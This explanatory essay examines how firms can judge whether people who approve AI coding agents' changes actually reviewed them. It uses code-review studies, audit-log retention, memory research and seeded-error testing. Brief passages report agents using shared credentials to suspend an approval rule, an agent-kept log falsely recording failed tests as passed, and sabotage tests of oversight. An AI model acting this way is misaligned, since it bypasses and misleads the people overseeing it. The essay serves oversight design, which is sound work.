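A question that the approver asked before accepting the change is better evidence than time on screen, because it shows what the approver had noticed, although the approver may have forwarded a colleague's question or asked an AI tool to suggest one. It also matters whether the approver waited for the answer. *An empirical study of overlooked code review comments* found that in 80 open-source Java projects, about 7.5% of pull requests had at least one ignored review comment. An approver who asked why the new rule lets small payments pass, then approved it before anyone replied, had noticed the point but apparently did not think the answer could change the decision. Questions on the pull request last as long as the pull request does, questions in a chat channel last as long as the firm's chat settings allow, and questions asked in person leave no record.

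When an approver demands an edit and gets it, the records show both the demand and the altered code, but most approvals leave neither. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests that coding agents had written for popular open-source projects. The agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback in 28 of them (7.7%), and a reviewer made corrections directly in another 28. The researchers saw neither in 288 (79.1%), and the rest were unclear. They had excluded pull requests without any human comment, so visible revisions and corrections are probably even rarer among agents' pull requests in general.

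The subject of an edit matters too. According to Peralta and colleagues, reviewers commonly asked for missing tests or for changes to fit the project's conventions, and less often for changes to what the code did. If a manager insisted on a clearer name for the new rule, that is evidence only that they looked at the name. Review bots also ask for edits, and an agent may make them before any person sees the request. The repository keeps the edits as commits, but many teams combine all of a pull request's commits into one when they merge it. The main branch then contains only the final version, and the pull request is the only place to see what changed after the reviewer objected.

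Rejections are often no better documented. The same study examined 353 rejected pull requests and found no observable reason for 33.1% of them, usually because someone had closed the request without commenting.

Tests that the approver chose to run can be better evidence than edits. The tests in a company's automatic pipeline run whether or not the approver is interested, so a pass doesn't show that they paid attention. One of Manji's engineers, however, ran a test from an agent's change five times on a local machine. It failed three times, although it had passed in the pipeline, and the problem was fixed before the merge. Someone who does this is unlikely to have formed no view of the change. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

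A test on a laptop usually leaves no record unless the reviewer pastes the result somewhere. If the payments manager had run the new rule against last month's transactions, the firm's database might have logged the query, the account and the time. But an agent working under the manager's login would have left the same log entry, so the investigator would need a transcript to rule out the agent.

### Comments

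Software researchers were studying approvals without comments before coding agents became common. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) examined pull requests from five large projects. LGTM stands for "looks good to me", the usual phrase for approving a change. Because superficial reviews are hard to detect automatically, the study compared reviews without comments to reviews with them. Of the pull requests, 64.7% had comment-free reviews, and a manual check found superficial reviewing 3.5 times as often among these. They also tended to gain more commits after approval. However, the related issues were not significantly more likely to be reopened, so the study does not show that approving without comment let more defects through.

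The ratio of 3.5 is not enough to calculate how many silent approvals were superficial. If 2% of commented reviews were superficial, the ratio implies that 7% of silent ones were, and if 20% were, it implies 70%. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an 18% rate of "looks good to me" approvals and, from separate work, a 14% rate of shallow reviews. If these rates carried over to the projects that Gön and colleagues studied, most silent reviewers there had done some work. A missing comment is therefore only weak evidence against an approver.

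A comment is a reasonable sign of attention if a person had to think of it and type it, but a weaker one if an AI system can do both. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which reviewers who received a review written by ChatGPT Plus kept, on average, 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it pointed out. The reviewers considered most of those issues valid, but their comments reflected the model's findings as much as their own.

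Review comments normally last as long as the pull request, but even long ones may not show who drafted them. Shortly before the agent merged the seven linked requests at Bashi AI, an engineer approved those and one other within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. The survey answers suggest that review agents drafted such reviews and that an engineer checked the findings.

### Compelling a check and having a person perform it

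Besides these by-products, a company's tools might keep a record designed to show that someone checked the change. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) looked for such a record in what vendors publish. They collected 121 items, including documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), descriptions of platform controls for agents' work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the workflow into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result. For each event, they recorded who may act, who did act and under which identity, who must check, who bears the consequences, and what record remains.

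Several providers' terms make the customer responsible for checking AI output. GitHub's terms for individual users, for example, require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Yet across all 36 combinations of tool and event, Farrag and Saber found no documented record showing that anyone had carried out this duty. The records show only that an action took place. GitHub's audit log lists who did what and when, but its documentation describes no field for what an approver assessed, or even for whether a review was an approval or only a comment.

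Farrag and Saber first used a single scale on which a check was enforced, advised or absent. They abandoned it because one product did not fit, and instead asked two separate questions: whether a mechanism holds the change back until the check has happened, and whether a person performs the check. The answers can combine in any way. A required approval from a colleague holds the change back and needs a person. A required automated test also holds the change back, but software performs the check. Advice to read a change before merging it relies on a person, who can ignore it. Cursor's Bugbot reviews every pull request and flags problems without holding anything back.

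Cursor's approval agent was the one product that did not fit the single scale. A customer sets a maximum level of risk, and the agent estimates the risk of each change and can approve those below the limit. The check is compulsory if the repository requires approvals, but no person judges the change. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could allow its own review agent to approve changes, although the option is off by default.

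Requiring a person's approval isn't enough either. When GitHub's agent opens a pull request, the automated workflows normally don't start until someone with the right permissions clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the system enforces only the click, as the payments firm's approval step does. Bashi AI's rule didn't guarantee a person's click, because the agents had the same credentials as a person. Some sessions had also used those credentials to suspend the rule during the earlier transition.

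A second, independent coder agreed with 23 of Farrag and Saber's 25 classifications of the checks. Their claims that something is undocumented were less reliable. Later readers refuted five of their eight such claims about particular tools by finding pages that the first reading had missed or misjudged. Their central finding is also that something is undocumented, so it could be refuted in the same way. A second person reread the coding agents' documentation to check that finding, but Farrag and Saber report no second reading of the audit-log pages. The study has not been peer reviewed. It covers documentation, not practice, so a company may keep better records than its vendors describe, though it would have to set them up itself.

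Such records also have to come from a system the agent cannot write to. Manji's change log, which agents helped keep, recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they had not, because a script had read the wrong status. He argues that a record of a decision is not independent evidence if the agent could have written it, and that a person's approval should come from an identity that no agent holds.

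### How long the records last

According to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*, the log covers the last 180 days, but keeps events from Git, the underlying version-control software, for only seven. It shows only the past three months by default, so an investigator could easily conclude that a four-month-old event had been deleted. Only an organisation's owners can open its log, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, so a second-line team would need their help. Companies can keep the data for longer by exporting or streaming it before the events expire (GitHub, *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*).

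The approver's account name will probably remain available for years. The pull request has its own review record, separate from the audit log, and Manji took the account, status, revision and time of each approval from there. Farrag and Saber found no stated expiry date for pull requests. They nevertheless infer from the audit log's 180-day limit that, seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed it, which seems too strong. Information held only in the audit log disappears after six months, and this can include a marker that an agent performed the action. That marker would presumably not have helped at Bashi AI, where no agent had an account of its own.

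A company can also lose its review records by moving its code. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) points out that Git does not store data on code review. If the payments firm copied its repository to another platform and left the pull requests behind, it would still have all 900 lines of the rule but might have no record that anyone had approved them.

### How much the fifty seconds should count

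Suppose that all the investigators have is the manager's approval and the 50 seconds on screen. They want to know how likely it is that the approval was empty, meaning that the manager had formed no substantive judgement of the rule. They can estimate this by comparing how often real reviews and empty approvals are this short. The rates here are invented. Say that 5% of real reviews of large rule changes take 50 seconds or less on screen, and 60% of empty approvals do. The likelihood ratio is the second rate divided by the first:

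0.60 / 0.05 = 12

So short times are 12 times as common among empty approvals. Bayes' rule then says how far this should move an earlier estimate:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the investigators initially thought a real review and an empty approval were equally likely, the odds are now 12 to 1 in favour of an empty approval, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

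This figure depends heavily on the investigators' starting estimate of the share of approvals that are empty, which requires data on many reviews. If only one approval in ten at this firm is empty, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 12 to 9, or 57%. The figure also depends on how many innocent explanations the 5% includes. If the firm, like Bashi AI, often asks managers to approve a change again after a trivial update, perhaps 20% of real reviews end with an approval this short. The ratio then falls from 12 to 3, and starting odds of 1 to 1 lead to 75%.

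Suppose the investigators also find minutes of a design meeting, held two days before the approval, at which the manager and the fraud team went through the rule. The minutes may not be separate evidence from what the investigators already have. If they were, and if 8% of real reviews and 2% of empty approvals follow such a meeting, the meeting would be four times as common among real reviews. Dividing the odds of 12 to 1 by four would give 3 to 1, lowering the probability of an empty approval from 92% to 75%.

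That calculation is wrong because it treats the meeting and the short time as unrelated. A manager who has already spent an hour on the rule has less to read when the approval screen appears, so the meeting helps to explain the 50 seconds. The correct estimate has to use the rate of short times among people who had attended a meeting. Suppose this is 50% for real reviews and still 60% for empty approvals. Out of 1,000 reviews of each kind, the numbers are:

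| | Real reviews | Empty approvals | Probability of an empty approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds or less | 50 | 600 | 92% |
| 50 seconds or less, with a recorded meeting | 40 | 12 | 23% |
| 50 seconds or less, with no recorded meeting | 10 | 588 | 98% |

The minutes therefore reduce the probability from 92% to 23%. If the firm reliably keeps minutes, and the investigators search for a record of a meeting and find none, the probability rises to 98%. A missing record is much weaker evidence if managers often settle things in conversation.

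The table assumes that the fraud team presented the finished rule. If the agent wrote the 900 lines after the meeting, the manager could have judged only the policy at the meeting. The minutes would then support a finding that the manager judged the design, but the 50 seconds would still be strong evidence that the manager did not judge the code.

Suppose instead that there are no minutes, but the manager left a comment with the approval: "The lower limit for established customers makes sense, but let's watch disputes in the first month." Before AI tools could write such comments, perhaps 50% of real reviews had one this specific, compared with 5% of empty approvals, so the comment would have been ten times as common among real reviews. If the investigators treated it as independent of the time on screen, they would divide the 12 to 1 odds of an empty approval by 10 and get 1.2 to 1, or 55%,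 down from 92%.

If managers can get an AI tool to draft a comment from the diff in one click, perhaps 45% of empty approvals also have a comment. The ratio in favour of a real review is then 50/45, about 1.1, and the probability of an empty approval falls only from 92.3% to 91.5%. The comment is as sensible as before, but managers can now produce it almost as easily without reading the rule.

A comment is stronger evidence that the manager judged the change if it contains information that could not have come from the diff. If the manager wrote that the rule would have released 212 disputed payments in September, and the database log shows that a query from the manager's account returned this number an hour before the approval, few approvals given without judgment would leave similar records. Investigators would still have to establish that the manager ran the query, rather than an agent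 using the manager's login.

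## What the approver's own account is worth

Records seldom show what an approver thought, so the people running a drill will want to ask. The manager at the payments firm might answer that the new fraud rule relaxed the limits for long-standing customers, that the tests had passed and that the risk looked small. But even a manager who had never opened the rule could honestly give this answer, by working out what a sensible approver would have thought and mistaking that for a memory. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s, and their experiments suggest how to question an approver.

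### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

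Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). The figure was at most 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps, but still at most 27% at the time, even when the two faces were quite different. The researchers call this effect "choice blindness".

The reasons people gave matter more for a drill. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those given for real choices and those given for swapped ones. Some reasons could only have come from the swapped-in photograph, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed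 the swap but were too polite to mention it.

Choosing a face is very different from approving a fraud rule. Nothing depended on the choice, and people rarely need reasons for finding someone attractive. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested a task closer to an approver's work. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one, and the researchers swapped the chosen response in 200 trials. Some participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, but they had missed most of the swaps in their own trials, and nine of them had caught none. An approver's assurance that "I would have noticed" is therefore weak evidence, even if the approver can describe exactly what there was to notice.

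If an interviewer shows the manager the 900 lines and asks "Why did you approve this?", the manager can find reasons on the page, as the participants did in the photograph. The interviewer cannot use confidence or detail to tell these reasons from remembered ones, because the raters could not either.

### Remembering thoughts and explaining them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised a more general doubt about people's explanations of their own judgments. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

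Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for their reasons apply a general theory of what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of their own reasoning. The theory is often right, so a correct report does not prove insight either. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same thing, so an outsider could have supplied everything in the readers' reports.

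The two psychologists acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also said that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics objected that the psychologists had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found that participants had some access to their own processes. The experiments also compared groups, so they could not prove any particular shopper wrong. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to take up this neglected line of research. This method does identify individuals who give reasons that cannot be true.

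In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how far apart the two sides were. Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports, particularly those given during a task or just after it, as evidence of what a person was attending to. They were much more cautious about people's explanations of why they did something.

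One of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments supports this distinction. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers.

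An interviewer should therefore ask what the manager saw, believed and expected, and treat the answer to "why" as the least reliable part of the account. These questions suit a drill, because a manager who made a substantive judgement must have had an actual view of the change. The manager's word is not enough to settle whether that view could have led to a refusal, because that is a question about causes.

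### How the outcome changes the memory

By the time of a drill, the approver may know how the change turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested how such knowledge affects people's judgement. Students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read that one of the outcomes had happened. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 34% for those who had not been told an outcome and 57% for those who read that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

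Asking people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average difference was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the caution the officers had learned after defeats than students who read that the Gurkhas had won.

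Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect. Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms, and their titles are so similar that the two studies may overlap. Fischhoff noted that people can be right to revise a probability after learning what happened, because the outcome is evidence about the situation.

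That defence does not apply to people who misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had Israeli students estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their estimates. When asked after two weeks, 67% of students mostly overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. When asked after three to six months, 84% did. The difference between the two delays was borderline statistically significant. The bias was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened.

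If the new rule lets through a wave of fraud, the manager may sincerely remember having been uneasy about it, even though the unease began with the first losses. The manager may likewise remember having expected success if the rule works well. Hindsight affects interviewers too, because once they know about the fraud, the line of code that caused it looks like something anybody would have questioned. It is better to choose an approval whose results are not yet known, or at least to use an interviewer who does not know them.

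An unsigned web page, *Why Decision Reconstruction Fails*, calls reconstruction "inherently unreliable", partly because of hindsight. It cites no evidence, and its conclusion is too broad. Even if hindsight changes what the manager remembers expecting, a message the manager wrote before approving the rule still shows that they expected it to hold about 400 payments a day.

### Taking the AI's idea for one's own

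Working with an AI system creates a further difficulty, because a person may remember an idea correctly but be wrong about where it came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to come up with 40 brief ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. They said which ones they remembered working on and, for those, whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI support.

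| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |

Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own, and they were nearly as confident as when all the work was theirs. They were also slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A manager who read the agent's reason for a change and then reworded it in the approval note would be in much the same position.

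The experiment's task was difficult partly because participants saw only their sentences the second time and had to recall or infer where the underlying ideas had come from. They also had no reason to memorise anything, and nobody asked them to approve or reject the chatbot's suggestions. More importantly, knowing where an idea came from does not show whether somebody judged it, so an interviewer who learns that a reason came from the agent still has to ask what the manager did with it.

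Zindulka and colleagues also found that people recognised 87% of their own sentences but claimed to remember 39% of unseen sentences on topics they had worked on. If the same rates held for approvals, people who had reviewed a change would be only 2.2 times as likely to say "yes, I remember reviewing that" as people who had not (0.87 / 0.39). A "no" would be more informative, because people who had not reviewed the change would be about 4.7 times as likely to say it as people who had (0.61 / 0.13).

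In the best-known study of memory and AI-assisted writing, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had more trouble recalling their own writing and felt the least ownership of it. They also showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. The study is a preprint, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for the final session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative interpretation of the results.

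The brain measurements are of little use in a drill, because weak connectivity does not show that a person had no opinion. The finding on recall is more relevant, and the larger experiment by Zindulka and colleagues supports it. They estimate that participants failed to recognise about 12% of the solutions they had worked on when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, compared with about 2% of those they had produced alone. Approvers may forget an AI-generated change more easily than one a colleague wrote, even if they gave both the same attention.

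### The closed-book interview

In a closed-book interview, the approver answers questions before seeing the records again. The closest established technique is the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described in 1989 for drawing out what experts such as fire commanders know. The interviewer asks for an account of one difficult incident, goes through it again to build a timeline, and then returns to each point where the person could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they were trying to achieve, which options they considered and what they would have done if the facts had been different.

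The method depends on memory, takes time and needs a skilled interviewer. It also works best for unusual, memorable incidents, and most approvals are routine. A more serious limitation for a drill is that the method assumes there was a decision to describe. Klein and his colleagues could assume this because they were studying how experts had made their decisions, but a manager who never thought about the rule might gradually construct a decision to satisfy the interviewer after going over the same fifty seconds three times. A drill can borrow the timeline and the specific questions, but the interviewer should accept "I don't remember" and "I didn't look" as complete answers, and write down the first version of each answer before probing further.

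The interviewer should open with a broad request, such as "Tell me what happened from when you first heard about this change." The manager should not yet have the code, the AI's summary, the approval note or any news of the results, and the interviewer should ask whether the manager has looked at any of them to prepare. The interviewer can show the manager the records later, and should put whatever the manager adds after seeing them in a separate part of the notes.

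The next questions are about what the manager expected, doubted and rejected. "How many payments a day did you think the new rule would hold?" is better than "Were you comfortable with the rule?", because investigators can check a figure against a test result or a message from the time. Rejected alternatives are particularly useful because the manager can't work them out from the finished rule. If the agent first proposed a limit of 100 dollars and the manager insisted on 50, the rule contains only the 50. The manager might still invent an alternative, so the investigators should look for the earlier draft.

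Interviewers can test whether the manager had any source of information about the change besides the AI's summary by asking about facts the summary left out. If the rule exempts prepaid cards but the summary never mentioned them, the interviewer can ask how the rule treats them. A correct answer shows that the manager learned about the exemption elsewhere, though possibly from customer complaints a month after the approval. The investigators should therefore ask about features that have not come up since the approval. These features should also matter to the merits of the rule.

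The unseen sentences in the memory experiment suggest a way to check for guessing. The interviewer can describe ten features, five from the rule and five invented, and ask the manager which ones the rule contains. The interviewer should say at the start that some are invented, because tricking the manager would make the next approver less willing to talk. A manager who recognises four of the real features and none of the invented ones probably knows the rule. If the manager says yes to four of each, the answers are not evidence of knowing the rule, even if the manager sounded sure.

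Asking what would have led to a refusal addresses the condition that the manager would probably have turned down a materially worse rule. The manager may reply, "I'd have refused if it had released every payment from new accounts." But anyone who works in fraud prevention could say that, just as the students who had not read about the crib could predict its effect. The follow-up question should be how the manager would have found out that the rule did this. Logs may confirm an answer such as "I always look at the test results by account type first," while "The summary would have said so" means that the manager depended on the agent to disclose the fault.

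For the same reason, it is worth asking the questions of another manager with similar experience who has never seen the rule. If the second manager answers just as well, the approver's answers show only knowledge of fraud prevention, not whether the approver judged this rule before approving it. This takes an extra hour, but it is the most direct protection against a plausible account that anyone in the job could have given.

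The interview should also cover a decision that the same manager is known to have made without AI, to show how much the manager normally remembers. Suppose the investigators prepare eight questions about each decision. If the manager can answer six about a colleague's rule but only one about the agent's rule, the low score on the agent's rule is more worrying than it would be without the comparison. If the manager can answer only one about each, a poor memory or a long delay is the more likely explanation.

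The comparison works only if the two decisions were similar in size, importance and age, and if records show that the manager reviewed the earlier one. Firms that now use AI for nearly everything may find that their only decisions made without it are a year older, so the manager will have forgotten more of them. Even a well-matched pair is likely to show some gap, because people in the memory experiment were much better at recognising the work they had done alone. A gap of one or two answers out of eight should therefore count for little.

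### When a real judgement leaves no account

An interview can also fail in the opposite direction, when an approver did judge the change but cannot describe the judgement. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell, the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had solved it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint.

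Wilson and Dunn conclude in *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on how well people know themselves, that people can't observe much of their own minds through introspection, including processes involved in perception and in learning movements. Interviewers who equate judgement with the ability to explain it will therefore favour articulate approvers over skilled ones, such as an experienced fraud analyst who can't say why a rule is safe.

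Such a person can often demonstrate a skill that they cannot describe. The interviewer could show the analyst several versions of a similar rule, one with a serious fault, and ask which they would accept. An analyst who finds the fault in thirty seconds has shown that they can review a rule properly in a short time. This makes it more plausible that they judged the original change before approving it, but doesn't prove that they did, because it is evidence only of what they can do now.

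Apparent mistakes in an account can also be evidence of a real judgement. In the experiment with the photographs, some people who had received the wrong face gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, for instance that she was smiling when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. *Aligning to Illusions* reports the same for AI responses, where participants who had not reported a swap sometimes justified the response they had originally picked. If the manager praises a safeguard that existed only in an earlier draft of the rule, the interviewer should not just correct them and move on, because the remark suggests that the manager read the draft and may not have read the version they approved.

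An approver's silence is harder to interpret after a delay. This table uses invented rates for a case in which interviewers ask approvers for one specific, checkable detail about the merits of a change. The last column assumes that a real review and an empty approval were equally likely to begin with.

| | After a real review | After an empty approval | Probability of an empty approval |
|---|---|---|---|
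| Two days later, gives a correct detail | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Two days later, gives none | 10% | 80% | 89% |
| Six months later, gives a correct detail | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Six months later, gives none | 70% | 90% | 56% |

If an approver can give no details about a change after two days, that is strong evidence that they approved it without properly reviewing it. After six months, it raises the probability only from 50% to 56%, because most people who reviewed the change properly have also forgotten the details. A correct detail keeps much more of its value as evidence, since people who reviewed the change properly are still three times as likely to give one as people who didn't.

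It keeps that value only if the approver had no chance to learn the detail later. A manager who has worked with the fraud rule every day for six months will know a good deal about it even if the approval was empty. If this experience raises the share of empty approvers who can give a correct detail from 10% to 25%, the probability that the approval was empty is 45% after a correct answer and 52% after silence. The question then hardly distinguishes empty approvals from real ones, and the investigators should rely on what the manager wrote at the time of the approval.

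## What many approvals show when taken together

When neither the records nor the approver's memory settles what happened in one case, the organisation may have hundreds of other approvals by the same people. Together, these can show how often reviewers catch errors, how closely they follow the AI system, and roughly what share of changes they approve without judging them first.

The share of empty approvals also provides the starting estimate needed for the earlier calculation about the manager's 50 seconds. If 40% of approvals at the firm are empty, that calculation gives an 89% chance that the manager's approval was empty. This cannot settle an individual case, because about one in nine approvals that quick would still follow a real review.

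### Override rates

An override occurs when a reviewer rejects or alters what the AI system proposed. Firms can count overrides easily because their software usually logs rejections already. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* lists the number of overrides as one of the things an insurer should know about its AI-assisted decisions. It adds that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends keeping statistics on them.

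A reviewer with no overrides looks suspicious, but the suspicion depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Take an agent that is right 98% of the time and a perfect reviewer who overrides it only when it is wrong. The probability that this reviewer records no overrides in 100 cases is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. Among 50 perfect reviewers with 100 cases each, six or seven would probably have none. Over 500 cases the probability falls to about 0.004%, so a reviewer with no overrides by then has almost certainly missed something. But if the agent is really right 99.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer still has an 8% chance of no overrides in 500 cases. The firm therefore needs to know the agent's accuracy from some source other than the reviewers it is checking.

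A healthy-looking rate is no easier to interpret, because it mixes good overrides with bad ones:

override rate = (share of changes that are faulty × share of those the reviewer rejects) + (share that are sound × share of those the reviewer rejects)

If 2% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who rejects all of the faulty changes and no others has an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who catches only half of the faulty changes and also rejects 1% of the sound ones has a rate of 1.98%. A manager who knows the board watches the figure could reach 2% by rejecting two changes in every hundred at random. To tell these people apart, someone has to check which overrides were right and look for faulty changes that nobody overrode.

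Trends have the same weakness. If overrides fall from 5% to 2% over a year, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Insurance Thought Leadership treats a spike in overrides as a reason for more scrutiny. A slow decline deserves scrutiny too, because a firm can easily mistake tired reviewers for a better agent and cut back on review. In the article's example, an insurer's AI system raises output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while the review team stays the same size. A drop in overrides would then be poor evidence that decisions had improved.

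### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that a tester places among the items under review to see whether reviewers catch it. Because the tester knows where the faults are, they can count the ones reviewers miss, which override rates don't measure.

A catch rate based on a small number of seeded errors is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 30%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. A colleague who catches 10 of 20 has an interval from 30% to 70%, so the test does not establish that the colleague is better. With 60 catches out of 200, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%. Few firms could test one person on 200 errors, so it usually makes more sense to pool the results and report on the team.

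Even an exact catch rate doesn't show what happened in a particular case. A manager who catches 30% of seeded errors may read every change and form a view of each, but miss most of the faults. Or the manager may study three changes in ten, find every fault in those, and approve the other seven without reading them or forming a view.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how partial checking produces a middling score. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people. It checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as transposed digits or a number from another company, and the experimenters limited how many figures it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Every error it missed was on a line it had not checked.

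The same experiment shows that checking less can be a reasonable choice. In its instructions, a lookup takes 3 minutes and an escaped error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. An approver who knows that an agent is wrong 2% of the time might therefore skip most checks. A low catch rate may then reflect a deliberate policy, although nobody judged the unchecked changes.

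The choice of faults also affects the score. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review tools. The best tool caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the tools caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may differ from these tools, but a test with only wrong numbers would not show whether a reviewer notices a missing safeguard. In the fraud rule, a tester should remove a check on new accounts as well as change a threshold.

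Litvak did not measure false positives, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Both problems also affect tests of human reviewers. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the tester also has to count how many sound changes the reviewer rejects. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own, the catch rate will overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones.

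A firm can avoid that problem by studying faults that occurred naturally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people reviewed each AI-generated output, which defects it had, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review, between review and release, or only in use. If reviewers found 12 defects and others found 8 later, the reviewers appear to have caught 60%. But if another 10 remain undiscovered, the true figure is 40%. A tester who seeds faults knows exactly how many there are, but has to make them realistic, which natural faults already are.

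### Planting faults in live work

A reviewer who catches 6 of 20 seeded errors has approved the other 14. If the payments firm had planted those errors in live changes to its fraud rule, its own test could have released payments to criminals. The firm therefore needs a barrier after the approval that does not depend on the reviewer, such as a program that blocks any change on a confidential list of seeded items. The firm should try the barrier on a harmless change first, and someone who knows the list should be on duty during the test.

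Another developer or agent may copy the faulty code or build on it while it waits for review, so the tester has to find and remove those copies as well as stop the release. The tester also needs to label the change as a test in the approval history. Otherwise, somebody running a drill a year later might mistake the approval for a real one of a dangerous rule.

Testers should never alter a real person's file. A mistake planted in a patient's notes or a loan application could cause harm within minutes, and a reviewer might act on it outside the system by phoning the patient or another lender. Using an invented applicant avoids most of this danger, as long as the contact details lead only to the tester.

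Where even a brief fault would be dangerous, a separate copy of the system is safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends using one for a related test, in which experimenters instruct an AI system to sabotage research and count how often the organisation's oversight detects it. The paper acknowledges that using a copy makes the test less realistic. Reviewers who know that nothing they approve will take effect may behave differently, and if they also know they are being tested, they will presumably check more carefully than usual.

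Secret tests could make reviewers suspicious of the people who will later question them in a drill. The firm can announce that it seeds errors without saying when, and agree beforehand on how it will use the results. It should not discipline anyone for one miss, since even a reviewer who catches 90% of faults misses one in ten. Testing also takes time from real work. If a proper review takes 45 minutes per change, reviewing 20 seeded changes takes 15 hours.

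### Deciding again without the AI's answer

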